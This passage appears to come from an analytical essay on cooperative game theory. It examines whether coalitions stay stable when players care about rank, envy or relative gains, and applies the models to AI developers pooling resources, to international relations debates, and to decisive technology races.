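Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, found a similar dependence in a different setting, a theory of cooperation between agents in parts of the universe that can't affect one another. He assumes that each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the players. If outsiders respond to a departure with the worst option among those that are efficient for themselves, a core always exists. If they respond with a Nash equilibrium, in which each does what is best for itself given what the others do, the core can be empty. He explains that two players who cooperate may leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. This also happens with the developers, where C's utility falls from 1 − θ when all three work alone to 1 − 1.5θ when A and B pair up. But Treutlein's proof that a core always exists under the first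 response doesn't cover the developers, because what a developer adds to a pool depends on who else is in it.

Some kinds of rivalry don't threaten the core in this way. Atay and Trudeau consider cases in which one player's actions limit what others can do but don't directly affect their payoffs. Developers that draw on a fixed supply of chips would be an example if each one's revenue depended only on the chips it got. Under a mild condition on which actions are compatible, Atay and Trudeau prove that some division always gives every coalition at least its pessimistic value. Their guarantee doesn't extend to players who care about a rival's payoff as such.

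Cooperation can also be stable when spillovers help outsiders. In one of Abe and Funaki's examples, each coalition produces a public good, such as research that partly leaks to everyone else. If each new member raises the benefit to insiders by more than the benefit to outsiders, and by more than the previous member did, the grand coalition has a stable division however large the leak. The positional game has the same growing gains from each new member, but a coalition's success harms the players outside it.

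### Envy and the dislike of inequality

Concern for position affects the core differently from envy, although people often call it envy. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard model of envy in 1999. In it, a player loses α for each unit by which others are ahead of it and β for each unit by which it is ahead of them, both averaged over the other players. The first loss represents envy and the second something like sympathy. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, so being ahead never benefits a player in itself.

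The linear model violates that assumption. Dividing its utility by 1 − θ gives a Fehr-Schmidt utility with α = θ/(1 − θ) and β = −θ/(1 − θ). At θ = 2/3, for instance, α is 2 and β is −2, so a player dislikes each unit it is behind as much as it enjoys each unit it is ahead.

In a Japanese paper, Seiji Takanashi (2017) studies the core of three-player games with inequality-averse players who have Fehr-Schmidt preferences. He assumes that players compare themselves only with members of their own coalition, on the grounds that people are most aware of the group they belong to. He derives exact conditions for a division to be in the core and for the core to be nonempty. He also proves that if the core is empty at one level of envy, it is empty at every higher level.

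In one of his examples, three players, A, B and C, make 25 together. B and C can make 14 without A, but no other pair or single player can make anything. If nobody is envious and B and C get equal shares, A can take as much as 11, leaving them 7 each. When α is 0.8, A can take only about 9.5. B and C now need about 7.7 each to stay, because working with a richer A reduces their utility and they could avoid that loss by leaving.

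Sympathy, unlike envy, can either enlarge or shrink the core. In the same example, raising β from 0 to 0.5 enlarges it. When β is above 2/3, the core shrinks to the equal split, because a player who is ahead would rather give units away. Takanashi (2024) reports more generally, in *Analysis of the core under inequality-averse utility functions*, that more envy removes divisions from the core, while more sympathy does not always do so. An earlier version, a 2018 working paper, also covers players who care about whoever gets the least, and finds that the core shrinks as this concern grows.

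Two examples show that envy and concern for position are not interchangeable. In the first, the developers who produce 1 alone, 3 as a pair and 6 as a trio may feel any amount of envy but take no pleasure in being ahead. The equal split leaves nobody behind, so each has a utility of 2, and a pair that left could get no more than 1.5 each. The core is therefore non-empty at any level of envy, whereas a concern for position above 2/3 empties it.

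Now suppose that A makes 3 alone or with one partner, B and C make nothing without A, and all three together make 4. A must get at least 3, which leaves B and C at most 1 to share, so at least one of them gets 0.5 or less. If α exceeds 0.4, that member would rather earn nothing alone than earn so little next to A, and the core is empty. Concern for position does not empty the core here. At any θ below 1, the three can divide the extra unit so that no coalition wants to leave, because B and C cannot get ahead of A by leaving.

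The second result depends on Takanashi's assumption that a player who leaves stops comparing itself with those who stay. That may hold for people who change jobs or move to another village, but it is less plausible for a company that leaves a research pool and still competes with its former partners. If B still envied A after leaving, it would be better off staying, because alone it would have nothing and A would still have 3. Models that compare players only within their coalition therefore describe rivals poorly, because rivals keep competing whether or not they pool resources.

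### Being ahead as an end and as a means

The model so far assumes that players value a lead for its own sake. A company or state could instead have an *instrumental* concern, disliking a rival's gain because of what the rival may do with it. A competitor with more money can cut its prices or hire away researchers, and a rival state can turn a technological advantage into a military one. International relations scholars have long argued over how much of states' stated concern about relative gains is instrumental.

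The arithmetic may be the same for both kinds of concern. If each unit that rivals make on average later reduces a developer's own payoff by κ units, the developer's final payoff is πᵢ − κ × (average payoff of the others). This is the linear model with κ in place of θ, so the core of the 1, 3, 6 game is again empty when κ exceeds 2/3. Someone who saw only that the developers left the pool couldn't tell which kind of concern made them leave.

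If rivals promised never to use their gains against it, a developer that wants to be ahead because it fears such use would stop wanting that, while a developer that simply wants to be ahead would not change its mind. If monitoring or a binding contract lowered κ from 0.8 to 0.4, the core would reappear without any change in what anyone produces.

The result also depends on whom a developer fears. Suppose members of a pool can't harm each other, so only outsiders' payoffs count against a developer. The full pool then has no outsiders and is worth all 6 units, while a pair is worth 3 − κ. The core is non-empty however large κ is, because rivals that join stop being a threat. But a partner that has seen a developer's methods from the inside may be more dangerous than an outsider, and fear of this makes the full pool less attractive than the linear model implies.

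Instrumental concern has no natural upper limit, unlike a taste for position, which reaches its maximum at θ = 1, where only the lead matters. A gain that a rival can turn into a weapon might harm its victim more than it benefits the rival. At κ = 1.2, the developers' payoffs would sum to −1.2 if all three pooled and to −0.6 if each worked alone. Pooling would then make the developers worse off in total, because more output would mean more harm, and no way of dividing the output would help.

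A concern for rank can also come from a contract. Some firms pay managers for performance relative to competitors, so a manager may act as if θ were high while the owners care only about profit. *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes* (Guigou and de Lamirande, 2015) shows that managers on such contracts can do better by colluding, so relative-performance pay doesn't always prevent cooperation between rivals. It also shows that differences between the contracts make collusion more likely, contrary to the usual view that asymmetry makes collusion harder to sustain. The owners could change θ by rewriting the contracts, which no agreement between the companies could do.

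## When rank is the only payoff

A developer with a positional weight θ of 1 cares only about its lead, and it prefers a larger lead to a smaller one. In some contests, only the order matters. In a patent race, for example, the first inventor can earn the same amount whether the runner-up is a day or a decade behind. A *game of status* is a cooperative game whose outcomes are rankings of the players. In its simplest form, each player cares only about its own rank.

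Shubik (1971), in *Games of status*, found that two-player games without a fixed total payoff become purely competitive when status is all the players want. Suppose two developers each earn 2 working separately and 3 if they pool their resources. Pooling makes both richer, but it leaves them level, and neither can gain status unless the other loses it.

With three players, two can move up together at the expense of the third. Shubik found that games with more players allow such coalitions against individuals, but the outcomes depend heavily on how the players value status. His examples are peck orders and potlatches, ceremonies in which hosts raise their standing by giving wealth away.

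### The ranking cycle

Suppose that any two of the three developers A, B and C can impose a ranking, perhaps because their combined compute is enough to outdo the other. If the ranking is ABC (A first, B second, C third), B and C can join and impose BCA, which moves B from second to first and C from third to second. In every ranking, the developers in second and third place can each gain a place in the same way, by sending the leader to the bottom. No ranking is stable, so the core is empty.

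| Current ranking | Players who join | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | B and C | BCA |
| BCA | C and A | CAB |
| CAB | A and B | ABC |

The other three rankings form a cycle of their own, from ACB to CBA to BAC and back.

This cycle, unlike the one in the majority game, doesn't need side payments. A ranking has no ties, so one member of the winning pair always comes second and can do better by pairing with the player they left out.

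The game doesn't have to be constant-sum either. *Ranking Games* (Brandt, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) gives each player a payoff of 1 for coming first and 0 for coming last, but lets players value the places in between differently. If A values second place at 0.9 and the others value it at 0.1, A prefers a certain second place to an even chance of first or last, while the others prefer the gamble. The total payoff is then 1.9 when A is second and 1.1 when it isn't. The cycle still continues, because each step requires only that both partners prefer their new places to their old ones.

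The instability depends on every place being better than the one below it. In what Brandt and colleagues call a single-winner game, only first place is worth anything, so B and C have no shared reason to overturn the ranking ABC, since one of them would still not be first. In a single-loser game, such as a round of musical chairs, players only want to avoid coming last, so B is already content. Every ranking is stable in both games.

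Choosing the winner at random can bring the cycle back in the single-winner game. B and C could agree to toss a coin for first place, which gives each a half chance of winning instead of none. Brandt and colleagues point out that the expected payoff in such a game is the probability of winning. Players can divide that probability in any proportion, so A could offer B a three-quarters chance, and the offers would cycle as they do in the majority game.

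With more players, suppose that some coalitions are strong enough to take the top places for their members, and that other coalitions can secure only the bottom places. A strong coalition that excludes the leader can block, because its members can keep their order and each move up at least one place. If any three of five players are strong enough, for instance, those in third, fourth and fifth place can each move up two. A coalition that includes the leader can't block, because the leader can't rise above first place. A ranking is therefore stable only if its leader is a veto player, meaning one who belongs to every strong coalition.

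Suppose A makes chips that any winning pair needs. Then the rankings ABC and ACB are both stable. But A doesn't care which of the other two comes second, so if the players can pay each other, C could offer A a small sum to put C ahead of B, and B could make a similar offer.

Even if players look ahead, caution can't protect every ranking. In ABC, a cautious B might refuse to join C, because C could later join A and push B down to third. But if players in second place were always this cautious, C, once second, would also refuse to leave B, so B could safely join C and take first place.

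Polborn and Polborn (2025) study a related problem in *Power Consolidation*. Three agents in an authoritarian state share the spoils of office according to their power, and two can combine to try to remove the third. Such coalitions can form even though both members foresee that they will turn on each other if they succeed. Unlike in the ranking cycle, the loser is out of power and can't return with a counter-offer.

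Laboratory evidence suggests caution in predicting who will join whom. *Sequential games of status* (Laing and Morrison, 1974) reports three studies in which groups of three played a series of games, each player trying to finish with the highest rank in total points. A game-theoretic solution predicted the players' ranks much better with the added assumption that partners keep their existing order, as B and C do when they overturn ABC. With or without that assumption, it failed to predict which coalitions formed. The ranking cycle implies that the two trailing players always combine against the leader, but real bargaining may not follow that pattern so consistently.

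### Assigning places to outsiders

Shubik's 1971 paper derived status games from ordinary games with side payments. In *Games of Status Part I*, Quint and Shubik later found it more natural to start with the places each coalition can secure. The choice of starting point matters for developers because two companies that could earn most of an industry's profit might still be unable to build its best model.

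Quint and Shubik (2001), in *Games of Status*, distinguish *authoritarian* games, in which a coalition can assign places to outsiders as well as to its own members, from *oligarchic* games, in which it can assign places only to its members. With three players, a pair that takes the top two places leaves only one for the outsider, so the distinction makes no difference to the ranking cycle. With four, A and B could take the top two places in either kind of game, but only in an authoritarian game could they decide whether C or D comes third. Two states that controlled the supply of advanced chips might have that power over other states, but two developers that merely merged their laboratories probably wouldn't.

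Being able to place outsiders gives A and B something to offer C for its support, but it doesn't directly help them block a ranking, because they care only about their own places. Whether a core exists therefore depends on which places a coalition can take for its own members. If any two of three players can take the top two places, the core is empty, as the ranking cycle shows. Quint and Shubik study whether a core exists in oligarchic games.

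At the other extreme, a coalition might only be able to rearrange the places its members already hold. The problem then resembles a housing market in which each person owns one house and groups can swap houses among themselves. Bade cites Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf's proof that such a market always has a core. When everyone wants the same places in the same order, nobody can gain from a swap without someone else losing, so the existing ranking is the only one in the core. Concern for rank therefore empties the core only when groups can take places from outsiders. Developers would be in roughly the homeowners' position if their rank rested on assets that rivals couldn't take or outbuild.

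Quint and Shubik also consider a *secession game*, in which a group can leave and form a smaller society with its own hierarchy. The right to leave can have opposite effects, depending on what makes a place valuable. Suppose players care only about the number of their place, and the hierarchy ABC ranks A first, B second and C third. B and C will leave to become first and second in a society of two. But C would then rather leave B and be first in a society of one, so all three end up alone.

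If players care instead about how many others rank below them, every ranking is stable. B has one player below it in ABC and would still have only one in a society with C. The members of any departing group lose the outsiders who ranked below them, so they can't all gain by leaving.

Companies can rarely secede in this sense, because they still compete with their former partners after leaving a pool. A developer might, however, have its own hierarchy in a national market that foreign rivals couldn't enter.

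### Ties

If the leader is always vulnerable, the players could agree to tie so that there is no leader. Quint and Shubik (1997), in *Games of Status and Wealth and Status Part II*, define a version of the game that allows ties but analyse only the version without them, which they expected to be easier. Whether a three-way tie is stable depends on how the players value a shared rank.

Suppose first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. There are at least three ways to score a tie.

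| How players value a tie | Each player in a three-way tie | Each member of a pair that shares first place | Does a pair block the three-way tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint first is as good as first | 2 | 2 | no |
| Tied players get the average of the places they fill | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| Each player gets a point for every player it beats | 0 | 1 | yes |

The three-way tie is stable only if players value joint first place as much as sole first place. Much like the envious players, they then mind being behind but gain nothing from having others behind them. The same rule also makes a two-way tie for first stable. If A and B share first place and C is last, neither A nor B can do better by joining C.

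Under the other two rules, a pair that shares first place isn't stable either. A could join C and impose ACB, which raises A to 2 points and C from 0 to 1. The cycle can then continue. A treaty that guaranteed parity would therefore hold more easily between states that feared falling behind than between states that wanted to lead.

In some models of status, players tie in rank without any agreement. Haagsma and van Mouche, in *Equilibrium Social Hierarchies*, study players who each choose an action and care about both the action itself and the rank it brings. When the players care enough about status relative to their other aims, they all choose the same action. Haagsma and van Mouche also conclude that seeking status need not be socially inefficient.

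*Equilibria in ordinal status games* (Kukushkin, 2018) likewise gives tied players the better place. Kukushkin proves that with only two tiers of status, top and bottom, there is always an outcome where no group can make all its members better off by changing its own choices while everyone else's stay the same. With three tiers, there may be no such outcome. This suggests that developers could cooperate more easily if only being at the frontier mattered, and not their exact order there. But a group in Kukushkin's model can't impose a ranking on everyone else, as a pair can in the ranking cycle.

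### Buying rank

Players can also pay each other to accept a lower place. Quint and Shubik point to rich men who bought knighthoods and campaign donors who became ambassadors. In France before the Revolution, about 1,500 nobles gained their rank by buying offices in the Paris Chamber. Their 2001 paper adds a transferable resource to the model, producing "games of wealth and status".

Suppose each step up the ranking is worth w units of money to every developer, so first place is worth 2w, second w and third nothing. If the developers have only rank to divide, payments between them don't create a core, because the three places are worth 3w in total and any two developers can take all of it by claiming the top two. This is the majority game with a prize of 3w.

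Payments can create a core when pooling also produces something. Let each developer again produce 1 alone, 3 in a pair and 6 with both others. The full pool is then worth 6 + 3w and a pair is worth 3 + 3w. The three-player condition for a core becomes

3(3 + 3w) ≤ 2(6 + 3w), which gives w ≤ 1.

| Value of one step up (w) | All three | A pair | Total needed to satisfy every pair | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
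| 0 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | many divisions |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.75 | many divisions |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 | equal total payoffs only |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | 13.5 | empty |

When w is 1, the developer in first place must receive 1 unit of money, the one in second place 2, and the one in third place 3. Each then has a total payoff of 3. This works only if the ranking depends on something other than money, such as the quality of each developer's models, because if profit determined rank, the developer that received 3 units for coming last would move into first place.

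One developer's strong desire for rank doesn't necessarily prevent a deal. Suppose a step up in rank is worth 5 to A but only 0.5 to B and C. A can take first place and 1 unit of money, while B takes second place and 2.25 units and C takes third place and 2.75. Their total payoffs are 11, 2.75 and 2.75. A and either partner could secure 13.5 by leaving but already have 13.75, and B and C could secure 4.5 but have 5.5. Even if A valued rank far more, the core wouldn't be empty, because B and C would still accept money in exchange for rank. The core can be empty when more than one developer strongly wants to be ahead. If a step is worth nothing to C but the same amount to A and B, the core is empty once that amount exceeds 3.

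The calculation assumes that rank keeps its value after a sale, which isn't always true. *A Theory of Association* gives the example of a prize for excellence that often goes to the highest bidder, which makes winning it less satisfying. Customers might likewise care less about which developer had the leading model if they knew its rivals had accepted payment to hold theirs back.

Money may also be a poor substitute for rank. In the model of workplace status in *Status and incentives* (Auriol and Renault, 2008), people with higher status are more willing to work for money, and better-paid people would work harder for more status. If developers or states were similar, a payment would mean least to the player in last place, whom the pool most needs to compensate. The fixed price w would then understate the cost of keeping that player in.

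### How well rank describes developers and states

Rank is a fair description of the payoff when a contest rewards the order of finish and ignores the margin. Brandt and colleagues give patent races as one example, and a government contract that goes to the best-performing model would be another.

The assumption that a company cares only about rank is exaggerated. Such a developer would prefer a profit of 2 when its rivals made 1 each to a profit of 100 when one rival made 101, and investors would be unlikely to tolerate that choice. A developer more plausibly values both money and rank, and whether its pool has a core then depends on how much money a place in the ranking is worth. States don't answer to investors, but they also have reason to care about how far ahead or behind they are, since being a month behind in a military technology is very different from being ten years behind.

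Developers can also be ranked in more than one way. Friedman's *The Economics of Status* argues, against the common view, that people who care about status need not be in a zero-sum game. Developers would not be in one if they wanted to lead in different things. Suppose A wants the best model for programming, B the best for scientific research and C the most users. If each cares only about its own goal, a pool of all three could let every member achieve it, and no two could do better on their own.

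## Two rivals and many rivals

Two players who produce more together than apart always have a split that suits both, so the core can be empty only with three or more players. Duncan Snidal found that states' concern for relative position harms cooperation most between two states and less as their number grows. Although these results seem opposed, both hold because they apply to different kinds of cooperation.

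### Grieco's argument

In the 1980s a group of scholars known as neoliberal institutionalists argued that states could cooperate without a world government, with help from international institutions. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood how anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, discourages cooperation. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

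1. No authority protects states, so each must see to its own survival.
2. A state's security depends on its capabilities relative to those of other states.
3. Cooperation can add to capabilities, and one partner may gain more than the other.
4. A state must therefore ask who gains more, and it may refuse a deal that would benefit both sides.

Kenneth Waltz had made a similar point in 1979. In a passage quoted in the Open University course *China and the USA*, he wrote that each state fears how the other "will use its increased capabilities". The course adds that states also compare gains because unequal interdependence can leave one state open to threats from the other.

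Grieco also wrote the argument as a formula. If a state gains V and its partner gains W, the state's utility is V − k(W − V), where k measures its sensitivity to the gap and is always above zero, even between allies. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) shows that the formula permits deals that Grieco's verbal argument rules out. Suppose a state expects 25 units from a deal, its partner expects 60, and k is 0.7. The state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts, although its partner gains more than twice as much. Dividing the formula by 1 + k gives the linear model for two players, with θ = k/(1 + k), or about 0.41 here.

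Grieco's formula and his verbal argument also treat being ahead differently. He calls states "defensive positionalists", whose main aim is to stop others from gaining on them, but under his formula a state also benefits from pulling ahead. In the 1, 3, 6 game, the equal split stayed in the core however envious the players were, but not when their desire to be ahead was strong enough. If states are as defensive as Grieco describes, his verbal argument gives much less reason to expect an empty core than his formula does.

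Lieshout also objects that a state should compare a deal with what would happen without it. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an ally even if the ally gains far more.

### Two states

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepts that states may seek relative gains. He finds that with two states this concern impedes cooperation and gives a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did.

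We can see the effect by subtracting θ times the other state's payoff from each state's own. In this table, two states choose whether to pool their research or hold it back. The numbers are illustrative, not Snidal's, and A's payoff comes first.

| Choices | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pool | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |
| A pools, B holds back | 0, 4 | −2, 4 | −4, 4 |
| A holds back, B pools | 4, 0 | 4, −2 | 4, −4 |
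| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The game is already a prisoner's dilemma at θ = 0, and concern for position makes it worse. As that concern grows, the amount each state gains when both pool instead of both holding back falls from 2 to 1 to 0. The extra payoff from cheating on a partner who pools rises from 1 to 2.5 to 4.

If the states play repeatedly and stop pooling for good once either cheats, they can sustain cooperation only if they care enough about the future. At θ = 0, each must value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. At θ = 0.5, the minimum rises to 5/7. At θ = 1, they cannot sustain cooperation if they discount the future at all.

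Suppose a state that holds back alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the research is of little use without a partner. Then neither state has a reason to cheat on a partner who pools unless θ exceeds 1/3. At θ = 0.5, they can keep pooling if they value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This fits Snidal's finding that relative gains matter much less if the original game was not a prisoner's dilemma, though with these numbers cooperation becomes equally hopeless in both games at θ = 1.

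The repeated game is about whether partners will keep their promises, while the core assumes they will and depends only on whether some division is acceptable to everyone. Suppose two developers make 1 each alone and 3 together. At θ = 0, any division that gives each between 1 and 2 is in the core. At θ = 0.5, each must get between 1.33 and 1.67, and at θ = 1 only the equal split remains. Even that split gives neither developer a reason to pool, because at θ = 1 each cares only about its lead over the other, and neither has a lead before or after pooling.

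If the developers start out unequal, the division has to preserve the gap between them. Suppose A makes 2 alone, B makes 1, and together they make 4. At θ = 1, the only division in the core gives A 2.5 and B 1.5.

Disagreement over how to divide something fixed doesn't empty a core. Even two players who care only about their own payoffs disagree about which division to choose, but they may still prefer every division in the core to no agreement. People sometimes call the gains from such a division relative simply because the total is fixed. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) takes this view from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner and gives the example of the 1993 border agreement between China and India, in which India accepted less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

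### Where the concern comes from

In another 1991 article, Robert Powell questioned whether states' preferences were the right explanation for their behaviour. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has many competitors or none, and they explain its behaviour by the market it faces. Powell treated states the same way, holding their aims fixed and varying the cost of using force.

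Suppose two states, A and B, care only about their own payoffs. Pooling gives A 2 units and B 6, and B could then use its advantage to seize 3 units from A. If B would lose 4 units by using force, it won't use it, so A accepts the deal. If B would lose only 1 unit and the other payoffs stay the same, A expects B to seize the 3 units and leave it with −1, so A refuses.

As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains, Powell argued in 1994 that concern for relative gains is an effect of the security environment and itself needs explaining. If so, the concern is instrumental, and an agreement that made states lose more by using force could reduce it.

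Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that relative gains can block a deal that would benefit both sides only if the states can't credibly promise not to use their gains to extract more later, and can't divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative power. The threat of ordinary retaliation may not make such a promise credible, because a partner that has grown strong enough no longer needs to fear it.

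In the example, an even split of the 8 units would remove B's advantage. Fearon notes that Snidal had raised this possibility, and that Grieco answered in 1993 that states sometimes receive unequal gains and can't be expected to routinely bargain the difference away. Grieco's point about practice is fair, but it doesn't explain why bargaining fails. Fearon suggests that the states may be fighting over the terms, or that they may be very averse to risk and unsure who will gain more. The second explanation seems plausible for joint research, since partners can't know in advance who will make the best use of the results.

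### More than two states

A partner's gain counts for less when there are more states. In Lieshout's deal, one state gains 25 and its partner gains 60. If θ is 0.8 and no other state gains anything, then with two states the first state's utility changes by 25 − 0.8 × 60 = −23, so it refuses. With three states, the partner is only one of two rivals, and the change is 25 − 0.8 × 30 = 1. With five, it is 13. The first state still loses ground to its partner, but it gains ground on the states outside the deal.

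Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated these results in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with another proof that the effect shrinks as states are added, without relying on the assumptions Grieco disputed. Grieco thought Powell's model was constructive but said it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell defended the value of trying different assumptions about preferences and constraints. Snidal's proof is a strong mathematical answer, but it can't show how widely real states spread their concern among rivals.

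The result also doesn't show that a pool of all the developers becomes easier to sustain. In the 1, 3, 6 game at θ = 1, each developer has a utility of 0 whether all three work alone or all pool and split equally, but two that pool without the third have 0.25 each. A third developer therefore gives two rivals a reason to cooperate that they would not have on their own, which is that they can get ahead of the third.

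The same is true of larger groups. Suppose there are ten developers and output keeps growing with bloc size in the same way, so that a bloc of four makes 10, a bloc of five makes 15 and so on. The members split their output equally, and everyone outside the bloc works alone.

| θ | Bloc size that is best for its members |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | all 10 |
| 0.6 | 8 or 9 |
| 0.8 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 or 6 |

Each new member raises output per head but leaves one fewer outsider to be ahead of. If the outsiders would form their own bloc in response, the best size at θ = 1 rises to seven or eight, because a bloc of five would face a rival of equal size. Concern for position can thus favour a bloc over a universal pool, and proposals for allied states to pool AI resources describe such a bloc. The bloc may not last either, since outsiders can offer its members more to switch.

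Models of war also change when a third party enters. In the standard bargaining model, two states that are fully informed and can keep their promises always have some agreement that both prefer to fighting. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that this result depends on having exactly two participants. With three, war can be an equilibrium even when all of them are fully informed and can keep their promises.

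*Realism versus neoliberalism* describes a game in which countries can maintain either a balance of power or collective security. Collective security guarantees every country's survival, so countries can pursue absolute gains. Under a balance of power, some countries may not survive, so they must all watch their relative shares. But collective security is not always a strong equilibrium, meaning one in which no group can do better by changing its actions together. It may therefore fail if several countries can leave at once, even when no single country wants to leave alone.

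Threatening to form a smaller bloc can also help bring about a wider agreement, because holding out is riskier when the others can proceed alone. Fearon cites the negotiations over the Single European Act, in which France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves when talks with Britain stalled. Such a threat works best when the core is not empty, since counter-offers could otherwise draw members away from the smaller bloc.

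### Two large rivals and many small ones

The number of states matters less if two of them are far more powerful than the rest. Snidal concedes that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central.

Suppose there are ten states and θ is still 0.8. If a state cares equally about all nine others, the deal that gives it 25 and its partner 60 raises its utility by about 19.7. But if the partner is its one great rival and accounts for 90% of its concern, the deal changes its utility by 25 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 60 = −18.2. This is close to the −23 of the two-state case because the eight small states hardly affect the result.

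Lieshout argues that states are less sensitive to unequal gains when their capabilities differ. If so, a large state could let a small partner gain more from a deal than it would let its main rival gain. Two large rivals would then each find it easier to recruit small partners than to cooperate with each other.

A small party could still break up a pool of two large rivals by joining one of them, but the pool may be able to pay it not to. Suppose two large developers, A and B, make 4 each alone and 10 together. A small developer, C, makes 1 alone. C and either large developer make 5.5 together, and all three make 12. A and B each care about their own payoff minus θ times the other's, while C cares only about its own.

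The division (5.25, 5.25, 1.5) is in the core at every θ. If A left with C, C would want at least 1.5. That would leave A with 4, no more than B could make alone. Without C, A and B would have only 10 to share, less than the 10.5 they already receive. C gets half a unit more than it makes alone, which is the amount it could add to either side.

A and B may still see little point in joining. At θ = 0.9, each gains 1.25 in output from the pool but only 0.125 in utility, so even a slight fear that the other will cheat could deter them.

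## Winner-take-all prizes and decisive leads

Whether three developers racing for a single prize can agree to pool their resources depends partly on how much a pair's extra resources improve its chances of winning. In the majority game, any two of the three players are sure of the prize, and the core is empty. But in a technology race, the side with more resources doesn't always finish first.

### From resources to chances

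Suppose three developers with equal resources compete for a prize worth 1. Each coalition's chance of winning is proportional to its resources raised to the power m, the *decisiveness* of the race. A pair has twice the resources of the third developer, so it wins with probability 2ᵐ/(2ᵐ + 1). All three together are certain to win. The developers care only about the prize and can divide it as they like.

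At m = 1, the race works like a raffle in which each unit of compute is a ticket. A pair that leaves the pool has a 2/3 chance of winning, but under the equal split it already has 2/3 of the prize. No pair has a reason to leave, so a single prize isn't enough to empty the core. The pool also offers little, because each developer trades a one-in-three chance of winning the prize for a guaranteed third of it, which is an improvement only if the developer dislikes risk.

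At m = 2, a pair wins with probability 4/5. Satisfying all three pairs would take 1.2 prizes, but there is only one, so the core is empty. As m grows, the pair's chance of winning approaches 1 and the game approaches the majority game.

The last column of the table adds the output from the earlier example, in which a lone developer makes 1, a pair makes 3, and all three together make 6. The developers are assumed to keep this output no matter who wins the prize.

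| m | Pair's chance of winning | Prizes needed to satisfy every pair | Core with the prize alone | Largest prize that leaves a core when there is also output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | equal split only | no limit |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 1.11 | empty | 13.9 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | empty | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.33 | empty | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.50 | empty | 3.0 |

At m = 1, no prize is large enough to empty the core. At m = 2, the pool has a stable division even if the prize is worth 7.5, more than everything else the developers produce. At m = 10, a prize of just over 3 empties the core.

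The threshold of m = 1 is the same for any number of equal developers. If some leave and the rest stay together, the leavers' odds of winning are the ratio of their resources to the others' resources, raised to the power m. A majority that leaves therefore gets more than its proportional share of the prize only when m is above 1.

Unequal resources reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Suppose A has 80% of the compute, B and C have 10% each, and m is 2. The core is still empty, but an extra 2% of the prize would make it non-empty, compared with 20% for three equal developers. A wins so often on its own that B and C have little to offer A or each other.

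Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, describes an extreme case from the political scientists Niou and Ordeshook. In their model, any group of countries with more than half of all resources can seize the rest. The core is empty unless one country holds exactly half. In that case, the others can't overpower that country, and the model assumes that no country tries to get more than half because doing so would threaten the survival of the rest.

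When m is below 1, the answer depends on what the outsiders do. At m = 0.5, a pair wins with probability 0.59 and the third developer with probability 0.41. If C leaves the pool and expects A and B to stay together, it expects 0.41 of a prize, more than the 1/3 it gets from an equal split. The same is true for A and B, and the three claims add up to 1.24 prizes, so the core is empty. If C instead expects A and B to split up, it expects only 1/3 and gains nothing by leaving. No pair gains by leaving either, so the equal split is stable.

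A and B would do better apart, with a combined chance of winning of 2/3, compared with 0.59 together. C should therefore expect them to split up unless a contract holds them together. A race might work this way if merged laboratories pursued only one approach when separate ones would have tried several.

### Danger and information in decisive races

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how decisiveness affects two states that race to build a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Each state has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, so safety slows it down. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster when it uses the technology.

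A state that wins safely gets 1, and both states get 0 if there is a disaster. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*, the utility it loses because the rival succeeded first.

In this model, a state's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two performance levels, not their ratio, so m is on a different scale here than in the table. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it 95%.

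Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chances of winning. When states don't know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises with the race's decisiveness, m, whenever there is any risk. When they do know, the risk is higher at very large m than near zero, although in the simulations it falls slightly once m passes 20.

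Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by its enmity, up to 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe. If it is 0.09 ahead, its safety level is 0.1 and there is a 90% chance of disaster.

States that discover they are far apart in capability therefore compete less, while states that discover they are close take more risks. The first effect dominates when m is low and the second when m is high. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6. Rivals who negotiate over a pool are likely to learn how close they are, so if the talks fail, a highly decisive race could be more dangerous than it was before the talks.

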